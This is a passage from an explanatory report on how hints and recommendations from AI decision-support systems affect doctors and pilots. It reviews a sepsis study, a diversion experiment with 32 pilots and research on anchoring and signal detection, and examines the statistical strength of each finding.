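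The pathologist can ignore the suggestions at any point and examine all the tissue as usual, which Linköping University describes as a safety barrier and a way to build trust. Most users looked at the suggestions but ignored them at first, then used them more as their confidence grew. The aims of safety and trust conflict to some extent, since a pathologist who trusts the tool will search the unmarked tissue less often. The tool can also learn from the pathologist's verdict on each marked area, but it can be corrected for a missed tumour only if someone searches the rest of the sample.

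### Suggesting a test

The cockpit table and the pathology tool direct users to information that already exists. The redesigned sepsis tool that Zhang and colleagues describe suggests laboratory tests that could give the doctor useful new information.

A test is informative if its possible results would change the estimated risk by a lot. Suppose a patient's estimated risk is 30% (the figures are again invented). Test A has a 40% chance of raising the estimate to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. Test B would move it to 32% or 28%, with equal chances. Only test A is likely to affect what the doctor does next, so the system would suggest it.

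Suggesting a test is a hint to a doctor deciding whether to treat for sepsis, because it points out missing information and leaves that choice open, but it is a recommendation to a doctor deciding which test to order. A wrong suggestion would still waste blood, money and time, but it would not directly decide the treatment.

### Eight kinds of cue in intensive care

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how different pieces of AI output affect doctors who treat sepsis. They regard every screen as a collection of "reasoning cues", pieces of information that can each influence a decision. A recommendation is one kind of cue, so their framework covers both hints and recommendations.

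They began by joining six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. Practice varied widely between doctors, especially in how much fluid they gave, and the doctors most wanted help with complex cases. The researchers then built a system that finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and derives eight cues from them:

| Cue | What the doctor sees | What it mainly did |
|---|---|---|
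| Typical features | How the patient resembles similar patients | Nothing that the researchers noticed |
| Unusual features | How the patient differs from them | Made doctors investigate contradictions |
| Risk score | How many of them died or later needed drugs to raise blood pressure | Confirmed a plan, or prompted a cautious trial treatment if the risk was middling |
| Risk under a plan | Whether those who received a certain treatment did better or worse | Helped doctors choose between plans |
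| Frequency of a plan | How often other doctors chose it | Made doctors doubt a rare choice |
| Consensus | Whether more than 60% of similar cases had the same treatment | Settled close choices, or showed that several were acceptable |
| Mention of a plan | The treatment appears on the screen | Made doctors consider it |
| Recommended plan | The treatment appears as the best one | Doctors accepted, adapted or rejected it |

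Seven screens combined these cues in different ways. Twenty-five doctors, late in their specialist training, thought aloud as they decided how to treat four complex patients from real hospital records. Each doctor used a different screen for each of three patients and had no AI for the fourth.

In one case, a hint about a danger led to bolder treatment. The screen of unusual features listed a patient's history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. But her notes described a recent heart scan that showed no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the hint spent extra time on this contradiction, decided that the disease had gone and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than one litre, and the system's own data supported giving no fluid. The hint had an effect because it made the doctors look again,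 but the study did not assess whether this improved her treatment.

Simply mentioning a treatment also seemed to matter. For a man who may have had too much fluid in his lungs, several screens mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 doctors who saw the mention, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. If the mention had no effect, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues also picked this case because the pattern was so consistent, so the figures justify testing the effect but don't measure its size. On the scale used earlier, a mention is a shortlist and therefore counts as a recommendation, even when the screen gives no opinion on the treatment.

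Information about what colleagues had done also influenced doctors. One doctor wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that hardly anyone had done this for similar patients, and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. For another patient, many doctors hesitated between fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. All who learned that most colleagues had not given the drugs chose fluids. Past practice is not always good, though, and some doctors rejected the consensus because they thought their colleagues intervened too soon.

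Direct recommendations had less influence than their acceptance rate suggests. All six doctors who got a plain recommendation for the man with fluid in his lungs followed it, but most doctors who saw other screens reached the same assessment. Doctors rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment. When they did, something surprising on the screen had first led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition.

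Sivaraman and colleagues identified eleven such patterns of influence, but they did not measure whether any cue improved decisions. Only five or six doctors used each screen with each patient, and most screens combined several cues, so it is hard to tell which cue had the effect. They suggest a later experiment that removes cues from the same system one at a time.

For decisions that guidelines already settle, the doctors wanted the AI only to confirm the standard treatment. For harder decisions, they preferred figures from similar patients to general advice. Like the pilots, some complained about clutter, and one asked why the screen showed treatments that no reasonable doctor would choose. But several were frustrated when the interactive screens gave no prediction for a plan they thought promising. The screens left out the prediction for any treatment that fewer than ten of the 100 similar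 patients had received.

The pilots and doctors also cared about when a hint appeared. Several pilots wanted hints during normal flight, so that they would know the surroundings before an emergency. The doctors, who already had a sick patient in front of them, wanted to form their own impression before seeing what the AI flagged as unusual. One doctor would have started with the normal treatment for a patient with an unusual heart rate, and thought harder about the heart rate only if the patient did not improve.

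## The experiment with 32 pilots

To test whether hints change how pilots decide, Zhang and colleagues built four versions of their cockpit system and had eight pilots use each one in a flight simulator. They expected recommendations to lead pilots to reason backward and hints to help them reason forward. They predicted that pilots with hints would overrely on the system less but take longer to decide, and they hoped that combining hints and recommendations would be safer and faster.

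| Version | During normal flight | After something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | A table of airports without marks |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports, with failed or barely met criteria in red or yellow |
| Hints | A table with red and yellow marks | The same table, with the marks adjusted to the emergency |
| Combination | A table with red and yellow marks | The same as in the recommendations version |

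Even the version without AI helped pilots, because it collected facts they normally have to look up in several places. The experiment therefore compared a good table with the same table plus AI.

### Three flights

The 32 pilots came from four German airlines. Thirty were first officers and two were captains, and half had flown at most one diversion themselves. The four groups had similar experience, with median flying hours between 2,450 and 2,750.

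Each pilot sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320, with the diversion system on a tablet beside the controls. Every flight began a couple of minutes before something went wrong. Pilots with hints or the combination could study the table during those minutes, while the others could open it only after the problem occurred. The pilots thought aloud and announced where they would land, but did not have to fly there. The researchers encouraged them to consider anything they would consider on a real flight, and told them that the AI used only the facts in the table.

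All the pilots flew the same three flights in the same order. The researchers had worked out the details with a focus group of four other pilots.

- An engine fails as the aircraft climbs out of Geneva towards London. The system recommends Paris Charles de Gaulle, and the researchers expected pilots to agree.
- A passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommends Casablanca, the nearest airport. The focus group had preferred to stay in Europe, so the researchers expected resistance.
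- A power cut closes Hamburg about an hour before an aircraft from Egypt is due to land there. The system recommends Hanover, which looks good but has a problem that is missing from the table.

After the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle. After the heart attack, 31 chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Seven of the eight pilots without AI chose Casablanca, so the recommendation probably made no difference. The heart attack flight therefore did not show how pilots respond to advice they dislike, and all the study's findings about bad advice come from the Hamburg flight.

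### Plans made before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the pilots' spoken thoughts from all 96 decisions. They noted which airports each pilot considered and how the pilot chose between them.

The groups differed most clearly after the heart attack, the most urgent of the three problems. Some pilots with access to the hints had used the quiet minutes to decide where they would go in an emergency. Five of the eight in the hints group used such a plan when the passenger fell ill, as did three of the eight in the combination group. Three pilots in each group used what they already knew about the weather and other conditions, and only had to add details such as the distance to a hospital.

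Six pilots in the combination group treated the recommendation of Casablanca as confirmation of their own idea, compared with two in the group that had only recommendations. Pilots in the recommendations-only group were more likely to reason backward, starting from the recommended airport and then checking it.

These counts probably make the groups look more different than they were. The researchers recorded a prepared plan only when a pilot had used the table in normal flight, which two of the groups could not do. Pilots in those groups also tried to prepare, using the simulator's other instruments. Pilots with hints also often checked only one airport, the nearest, which was at the top of their table. Three checked whether it would work and two confirmed that it was the best, compared with four for each in the recommendations group. Zhang, who had devised the study, also coded most of the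 transcripts.

The prepared plans were much less useful on the other two flights. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, so they had to reorient themselves. Two pilots in the hints group and none in the combination group used a prepared plan. On the Hamburg flight, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. Instead, they had plenty of time and needed an airport near Hamburg, so their plans did not fit, and only two pilots used one.

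After the engine failure, pilots with hints still reasoned somewhat differently from pilots with recommendations. All eight pilots with recommendations considered the recommended airports, and only two also considered options of their own, compared with six in the hints group. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that pilots tend to return to backward reasoning when something interrupts them between normal flight and the decision. This is a serious weakness, because pilots would want the system's help in an emergency like an engine failure.

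The pilots also had more reason than usual to prepare during the quiet minutes, because they knew that they were in an experiment about diversions and that something would soon go wrong. The experiment could not show whether they would keep checking the table on an ordinary flight, when they might go for hours without needing it.

### The Hanover trap

The Hamburg flight was based on a real diversion, which the pilot who worried about foam carpets described in the 2023 interviews by Zhang and colleagues. Hanover was his planned alternative, but he expected many of the other aircraft bound for Hamburg to go there too. If controllers made him wait, he could end up with too little fuel to go anywhere else. He landed at an airport along his route instead, and Hanover did fill up that day.

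The experimental system had no data on traffic, so it recommended Hanover. To make Hanover more tempting, the researchers gave Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly worse weather, though all three remained usable. If a pilot asked what the airline preferred, the researchers answered Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. The system recommended Düsseldorf third and did not recommend Berlin.

The researchers only wanted to know whether pilots would think of the traffic. When a pilot said they would ask controllers about it, or assumed it would be manageable, the researchers replied that Hanover was already running out of capacity. The pilots who still chose Hanover had not considered the traffic at all, which the researchers counted as overreliance.

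| Choice on the Hamburg flight | No AI | Recommendations | Hints | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Düsseldorf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cologne | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frankfurt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilots who avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover, compared with one of the eight without AI. None of the pilots who received recommendations chose Berlin, although seven of those without AI did.

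Zhang and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, to compare each AI version with the version without AI. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the versions made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Here p was 0.02 for recommendations, 0.14 for hints and 0.28 for the combination, so only recommendations differed significantly from no AI.

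These tests do not compare hints with recommendations. Six pilots chose Hanover with recommendations and four did with hints, and the same one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.30 for that difference. The p-value is about 0.16 when recommendations are compared with the combination, with which three pilots chose Hanover, or with the hints and combination groups pooled, in which seven of 16 did. The study therefore does not show that hints bias pilots less than recommendations do, although fewer pilots chose Hanover with hints. If the true rates were 75% with recommendations and 50% with hints, an experiment would need about 50 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

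The study also does not show that hints are harmless. Four of eight is well above one of eight, and with so few pilots, a real increase could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Members of the team later made more confident claims than these numbers support. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) wrote in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that hints "led to less overreliance" than recommendations. Zhang concluded in his dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), that continuous support has advantages in appropriate reliance, efficiency and user acceptance. He also acknowledged that pilots with hints or the combination were still more likely to choose Hanover than pilots without AI. The original paper urged caution about the results for both versions because the groups were so small.

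The evidence that recommendations increased overreliance is stronger, but it also comes from few pilots. With recommendations, the estimated risk of choosing Hanover was six times as high as without AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the data are compatible with anything from no increase to a very large one. Multiplying the p-value by three, a strict way to allow for the three comparisons, raises it to 0.06. However, the result for the poor route to San Antonio in the earlier flight-planning experiment also suggests that recommendations increase overreliance.

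### Who thought of the traffic?

Choosing Hanover is an imperfect measure of overreliance. One pilot chose it without any AI to rely on, so some pilots will overlook the traffic whatever the system does. A pilot could also avoid Hanover without thinking of the traffic. Of the seven pilots without AI who avoided Hanover, two preferred Berlin because it was closer and never discussed Hanover in depth.

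The last row of the table shows how many pilots gave traffic as a reason for avoiding Hanover. Five of eight did so with no AI and five of eight with the combination, compared with three with hints and two with recommendations. None of these differences is statistically significant; even between recommendations and no AI, the one-sided p-value is about 0.16. Part of the clear difference in Hanover choices therefore comes from pilots who picked Berlin for other reasons.

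The results within the recommendations group fit the theory better. Five of its pilots considered the recommended airports, and none of them thought of the traffic. The other three ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options, and two of them thought of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that forward reasoning helps pilots consider things the system leaves out. But the pilots themselves chose whether to ignore the recommendations, and those who prefer to think independently may have been more likely to remember the traffic anyway.

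The pilots overlooked it even though the researchers had told them the AI considered only what was in the table. A general warning about missing facts evidently does not make people think of which fact is missing.

### Red marks on a usable runway

The hints group had no recommendation to follow, yet half of it chose Hanover. This may be partly because the system marked Berlin's braking action in red. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking action of "medium to good". Some other airports had the same mark.

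Pilots without AI saw the same value in plain text and either said briefly that it was not critical or did not mention it. Many pilots with an AI version also judged it not critical, but found the red hard to ignore. One pilot in the hints group said that red intuitively "doesn't look so good" and that this made her look at Hanover, although she knew the braking action was fine. Three of the eight pilots in this group looked for airports without marks.

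The runway was wet, so the mark was accurate, and the pilots understood what it meant. But the system's limit was stricter than their own, and the colour made a small problem look serious. The serious problem at Hanover had no mark because the system had no traffic data. A pilot who compared the two airports by colour would therefore have seen only the minor problem.

A more lenient limit for braking action might have removed this bias. Seven pilots stressed that marks must make sense to be useful, and they objected to the braking action mark in particular. Missing data is harder to fix, because every system will lack some fact that matters on some flight.

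The evidence that the red marks influenced pilots comes mainly from the pilots' own remarks. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many changed their choice because of the colour, or whether the three who looked for unmarked airports chose Hanover. The remarks are still useful because they describe how a hint could bias a pilot who knows better.

The red marks also complicate the result for recommendations, because that version coloured the same values. The system ranked Hanover first and showed red marks on Berlin, which gave pilots in the recommendations group two reasons to prefer Hanover. Some of the six may have responded more to the colours than to the ranking.

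The hints group had no ranking, unlike the recommendations group, and could use the table earlier. Even with many more pilots, this design could not show which of these differences mattered. Testing two versions that the experiment left out would help to separate the effects. One would give recommendations without coloured values, and the other would give hints only once the emergency had begun.

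### How long the decisions took

The researchers measured the time from when a pilot opened the system, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport. They had expected pilots with hints to take longer than pilots with recommendations, but found no significant difference on any flight. On the first two flights, pilots with recommendations tended to be slightly slower.

| Flight | Comparison | Average time saved | p-value |
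|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations against no AI | 85 seconds | 0.066 |
| Engine failure | Hints against no AI | 99 seconds | 0.025 |
| Engine failure | Combination against no AI | 119 seconds | 0.006 |
| Heart attack | Combination against recommendations | 82 seconds | 0.073 |

After the engine failure, pilots were considerably faster with any of the three AI versions than without AI, and the three versions did not differ significantly. Pilots compared several airports in detail on this flight, and both marks and recommendations helped them do this quickly. This is the best evidence in the study that AI saves time, although the result for recommendations narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

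After the heart attack, pilots without AI were about as fast as those given only hints or only recommendations. With so little time, most pilots checked only the nearest airport or two, which they could do without marks. Pilots given both hints and recommendations were 82 seconds faster than those given only recommendations. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to preparation. Many pilots given both already had Casablanca in mind for an urgent case, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots given only the recommendation had to check it first.

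The explanation fits what the pilots said, but the result is weak. The researchers counted it as significant at a threshold of 0.1, which is looser than usual. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. The speed advantage also appeared on only one flight. After the engine failure, pilots with the combination were 34 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the difference was not significant. On the Hamburg flight, pilots took about equally long with all four versions because nobody was in a hurry.

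The measured decision time also excluded the time pilots spent studying the table during normal flight. That is reasonable if the aim is to save time in an emergency. But the combination may not have reduced the total effort of deciding, since pilots may have done some of the work earlier. An airline would need to check whether its pilots have time for that work on an ordinary flight.

### From the simulator to a real cockpit

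Airliners normally have two pilots, who check each other's reasoning. In the experiment, a second pilot might have pointed out that other flights bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land. Zhang and colleagues tested pilots alone because pairs would have been much harder to recruit, and because they wanted to study how AI might affect pilots' decisions in future cockpits with one or two pilots.

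But a second person does not reliably catch such mistakes. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss problems the automated system failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unreported problems. The traffic at Hanover was an unreported problem. Nobody has tested crews on the Hanover trap itself, so two pilots might still do better there.

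The simulator also lacked some of the maps and calculation tools that pilots use at work, and the researchers played the airline and the controllers. In a real diversion, a controller might mention the traffic before the pilot asked, which would reduce the number of pilots going to Hanover, whichever version of the system they used.

Most importantly, the researchers designed the Hamburg flight to make the wrong airport attractive. This was a sensible way to find out what pilots do when the system is wrong, because waiting for errors to happen by chance would take far more flights. But the fact that six of eight pilots chose Hanover does not show how often recommendations would mislead pilots on real flights. That would also depend on how often the system recommended a bad airport, and the researchers assumed that a real system would perform well in most situations.

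The order of the flights may have mattered too. The researchers put the engine failure first to build trust, so by the time they reached Hamburg, the pilots who got recommendations had already received two that nearly everyone accepted. This is realistic for a good system, but the study cannot show whether pilots would have been more careful if the system had recently made an obvious mistake.

### What the pilots thought

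In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information. The version without AI also provided this overview. Several said pilots at some airlines fill in a similar table by hand when they work through FOR-DEC. But six found the amount of information overwhelming, and many saw the AI as a way to manage it. Fourteen said recommendations or a ranking helped them focus on good options, and 14 said the colours helped them spot problems.

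All the pilots accepted hints, but they disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added to a version without them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Opponents felt that a recommendation took them out of the decision. One worried that a pilot would see Hanover on the screen and simply go there. Other pilots saw no threat because questioning the system was part of their job.

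Support for hints was therefore broader, but each pilot had used only one version. Half had never seen the system recommend an airport, and the pilots without AI had seen no marks either. Many were judging an idea or a description, so their opinions are weaker evidence than if they had used both versions in an emergency.

The pilots also disagreed about how much the AI should take into account. One wanted it to stick to hard facts such as wind and fuel, and to let the crew consider matters like the airline's wishes or familiarity with an airport. Another wanted it to judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify landing outside the normal limits. The second system would be far more ambitious, and it would be harder to build without having it make recommendations.

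Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the figures covered, such as whether the flight time included the approach or whether the runway margin allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why the system recommended a particular airport. As in the earlier interviews, most pilots cared more about whether the AI's information answered their question than about how the AI worked. On Flight 3378, asking what the fuel forecast covered would have been more useful than knowing how the computer calculated it.

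Some pilots in the two groups with recommendations edited the criteria when their preferred airport was not recommended. They relaxed or removed criteria they thought unimportant to see whether the airport would appear, and if it did, they took this as confirmation of their choice. This is a questionable use of the feature, because changing the criteria until the system recommends an airport does not provide an independent opinion. One pilot could not get his preferred airport recommended, and this made him reconsider his decision.

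Several pilots suggested showing recommendations only after the pilot had decided. One of the two captains compared this to how he works with a first officer. If he says which airport he prefers and asks whether the first officer objects, the first officer will naturally agree. He therefore lets the first officer speak first, so that he gets an independent view, which may reveal a mistake in his own.

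## Anchoring, and how to measure the pull of a suggestion

People lean towards a number they have just seen, even when nobody is recommending it and it is obviously arbitrary. This is called *anchoring*. A first officer who has heard the captain's choice may agree out of respect for rank, but anchoring needs neither rank nor a recommendation, so a system that only gives hints could cause it too.

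### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the classic anchoring experiment. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what they thought the percentage was. People who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave a median of 45%. Rewarding accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

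An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, so the group that began with small numbers ended lower.

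*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the typical estimate in the higher group would exceed about 80% of those in the other group. The effect remained large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results, though its size varied greatly between studies. It was weaker or absent when people saw a number but weren't asked to compare it with anything. A figure in the corner of a cockpit screen may therefore influence a pilot less than one the pilot has to judge.

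### Why anchors might work

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and don't adjust far enough from it. *Anchoring Revisited* describes three other explanations. People may assume that an experimenter, like a helpful speaker in conversation, would mention only a number near the truth. A large number may make other large numbers come to mind more easily. Or, in an explanation called *selective accessibility*, people may test whether the anchor is the right answer and, while doing so, think mainly of facts that fit it. For example, someone who considers whether Germany's average temperature is above or below 20°C might think of hot days and then give a higher estimate.

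A fifth explanation, *scale distortion*, is that an anchor changes how people use a scale without changing their impression of the thing they are judging. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* illustrates this with animals' weights. Estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds affected people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but rating the raccoon's weight on a seven-point scale did not.

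None of the five explanations fits all the evidence. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reports that several studies looked for signs of adjustment in the standard experiment and found none, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* adds another negative result. The conversational explanation does not easily explain why a number from a wheel works as an anchor, or why anchors still work when experimenters tell people to disregard them. Selective accessibility depends on memory, but *Perceptual anchoring effects* reports anchoring in judgements of proportions that people could see. Anchoring probably involves more than one process.

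The cause of anchoring affects what designers can do about it. If people adjust too little, more time should let them adjust further. But if they think mainly of facts that fit the anchor, they may spend the extra time finding more of those facts. Selective accessibility closely resembles backward reasoning. A pilot who starts by asking whether Hanover would work will mostly notice reasons why it would.

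Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that researchers cannot yet reliably measure an individual's susceptibility. An airline therefore could not solve the problem by choosing pilots who resist anchors. Researchers can measure the average effect on a group much better.

### Two measures for numerical estimates

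*Weight of advice* measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a pilot expects to land with 2.0 tonnes of fuel, a system forecasts 3.0 tonnes, and the pilot changes the estimate to 2.4. The pilot moved 0.4 tonnes of the 1.0 tonne between the two figures, so the weight is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if the pilot had ignored the forecast and 1 if the pilot had adopted it completely.

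The vertical bars remove minus signs, which hides the direction of the change. If the pilot distrusted the system and went down to 1.6 tonnes, the formula would also give 0.4. Researchers can leave out the bars, which makes the second result −0.4.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reviews such measures and points out two further limits. Weight of advice does not show whether the change improved the estimate, and it is of little use for choices between categories. A pilot choosing between Berlin and Hanover, for example, cannot move 40% of the way from one choice to the other. Weight of advice is also hard to apply to hints, because a red mark on a crosswind gives the pilot no number to move towards.

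The *anchoring index* compares groups and needs no first estimate. Researchers show one group a low anchor and another group a high one, then calculate:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. The gap between the estimates was therefore about 36% of the gap between the anchors. An index of 0 would mean that the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

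The index suits plain data and numerical hints better than weight of advice does, because researchers can vary a number on the screen without presenting it as advice. But a high value does not always indicate a mistake. The index should be 0 for a random wheel, which provides no information about Africa, and well above 0 for a good fuel forecast. Similarly, if the pilot and the system were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, the best final estimate would be the average of their two estimates, which corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.5. The pilot who moved only 40% of the way would then have trusted the system slightly too little.

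### Is following an AI's advice anchoring?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat heavy reliance on an AI's answer as anchoring. They describe it with a formula for how a person weighs up a yes-or-no question, such as whether a student will pass a course:

odds of a pass = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

The evidence ratio is how much more likely the student's record is if the student will pass than if the student will fail. The AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's prediction, and the prior ratio is what the person believed beforehand. A perfectly rational person gives each its proper weight, so all three exponents are 1. In anchoring, β is greater than 1, so the AI's prediction counts for too much.

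In an invented case, the evidence in the record favors failure by 3 to 1, so the evidence ratio is 1/3. The person has no prior opinion, and an AI that is right 70% of the time predicts a pass. The ratio for its prediction is 70/30, or 2.33. If β is 1, the odds of a pass are 0.78 and the person predicts failure, but if β is 2, the odds are 1.81 and the person follows the AI.

Researchers cannot observe β, so Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI. In their first experiment, 47 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk practised on 15 students and then judged 36 more while seeing the AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each of the 36. For eight of the students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues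 concluded that extra time reduces anchoring.

To induce anchoring, the experimenters told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples on which it was that accurate. Its real accuracy on new students was 66.5%, and the reversed predictions reduced this to 58.3% in the test. In the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects that participants who acted on this false information were not biased, because they had good reason to trust the AI.

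This objection is strong in the invented case above. Someone who believes that the AI is 85% accurate should give it a ratio of 85/15, or 5.67. With β at 1, the odds of a pass are then 1.89, so a perfectly rational person would also follow the AI. We cannot tell from agreement alone whether a person weighs the AI too heavily or weighs it correctly but is wrong about its accuracy.

Collins also doubts the finding about time. The estimated effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and Rastogi and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. People may also be deferring to the AI unless they notice a clear reason not to, rather than adjusting from an anchor. Extra time would help in that case too, because they would have longer to notice such a reason.

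The second experiment, with 479 participants, included a group without AI. This time the AI lacked three useful facts that participants could see, including how many hours the student studied. It was right about 24 of the 40 students in the test. The table compares the group without AI with one that saw the AI's predictions and had extra time when the AI was unsure. The two middle columns are calculated from the accuracy and agreement rates that Rastogi and colleagues published.

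| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 70% | about 50% | 61.9% |
| AI predictions | about 81% | about 31% | 61.0% |

Rastogi and colleagues stress that the AI made people do worse when it was wrong. Collins replies that it also made them do better when it was right, and that nobody could avoid the harm without giving up the benefit. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out because the AI was about as accurate as the people. The group with AI also had less time for some students, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

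Collins thinks the more common problem is that people follow good advice too little. If the AI had really been 85% accurate, copying it every time would have beaten every group in the experiment. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The workers who tried to spot fake hotel reviews also did worse than the classifier that helped them.

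Collins is right that agreement with an AI is not in itself a bias. But a design can lead to bad decisions even when the user's trust was reasonable, and a designer has to care about that. Rastogi and colleagues note that real systems can also become less accurate than their users expect when new cases differ from the training data.

His argument also applies less well to the red mark on Berlin's braking action. Pilots who found the mark hard to ignore had already decided that it held no important information, so reasonable use of information does not explain its pull. In this respect, the mark is more like the wheel of fortune than advice from an accurate system.

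### Separating ability from the evidence threshold

A suggestion can change a person's decisions without changing how many of them are correct. *Signal detection theory* can reveal such a change when people answer yes-or-no questions and researchers know the truth. It uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of true cases in which the person says yes. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of false cases in which the person also says yes. Two measures follow from them:

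d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(80%) is 0.84 and Z(20%) is −0.84.

The first measure, d', is *sensitivity*, or how well the person tells true cases from false ones. (For the pathology tool, sensitivity had its medical meaning, the hit rate alone.) The second, c, is the *evidence threshold*, or how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. When c is 0, the person leans toward neither yes nor no. A positive c means the person says yes only when the evidence is strong, and a negative c means weaker evidence is enough.

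Suppose two investigators each examine 200 files, of which 100 really do match a suspect:

| | Investigator A | Investigator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 87 |
| Missed matches | 20 | 13 |
| False alarms | 20 | 29 |
| d' | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 1.13 − (−0.55) = 1.68 |
| c | −0.5 × (0.84 − 0.84) = 0 | −0.5 × (1.13 − 0.55) = −0.29 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% |

Investigators A and B are equally good at telling matches from non-matches, and their accuracy is almost the same. But B accepts weaker evidence and wrongly links nine more files to the suspect than A does. If an AI had led A to judge files as B does, a study that measured only accuracy would have shown almost no effect.

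The difference is easier to see when true cases are rare. If only 100 of 1,000 files match, A raises 180 false alarms and B raises 261. A's accuracy is still 80%, while B's falls to about 73%.

The right threshold depends on the use. A court would want a high one, because a false accusation is worse than a missed match. The designers of the pathology tool chose a low one to miss few tumours. Designers should worry about a system that changes the user's threshold without anyone having decided that it should.

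### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a change. They gave 290 people in Britain puzzles made of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some words were misleading, so a theme could seem present when it was not. Each person did ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten without. For the help, the researchers used answers they had generated beforehand with GPT-4 and set to be right 70% of the time.

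One group had no AI, and three received a recommendation, either alone or with something added. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation, much as in Miller's evaluative AI. The table shows how each kind of help changed the evidence threshold, c, compared with no AI.

| Help given | Change in c | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
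| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Recommendation and a way to explore other interpretations | −0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Exploring the evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold, so people said yes on weaker evidence. The change was largest in the group that received an explanation. Letting people explore other interpretations did not noticeably help when they also saw a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups.

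Benk and Miller conclude that people who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people without AI. The result doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because this group's threshold also fell, by about half as much as with a plain recommendation, and the study may have been too small to detect a change of that size. Based on the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes both no effect and the full effect of a plain recommendation.

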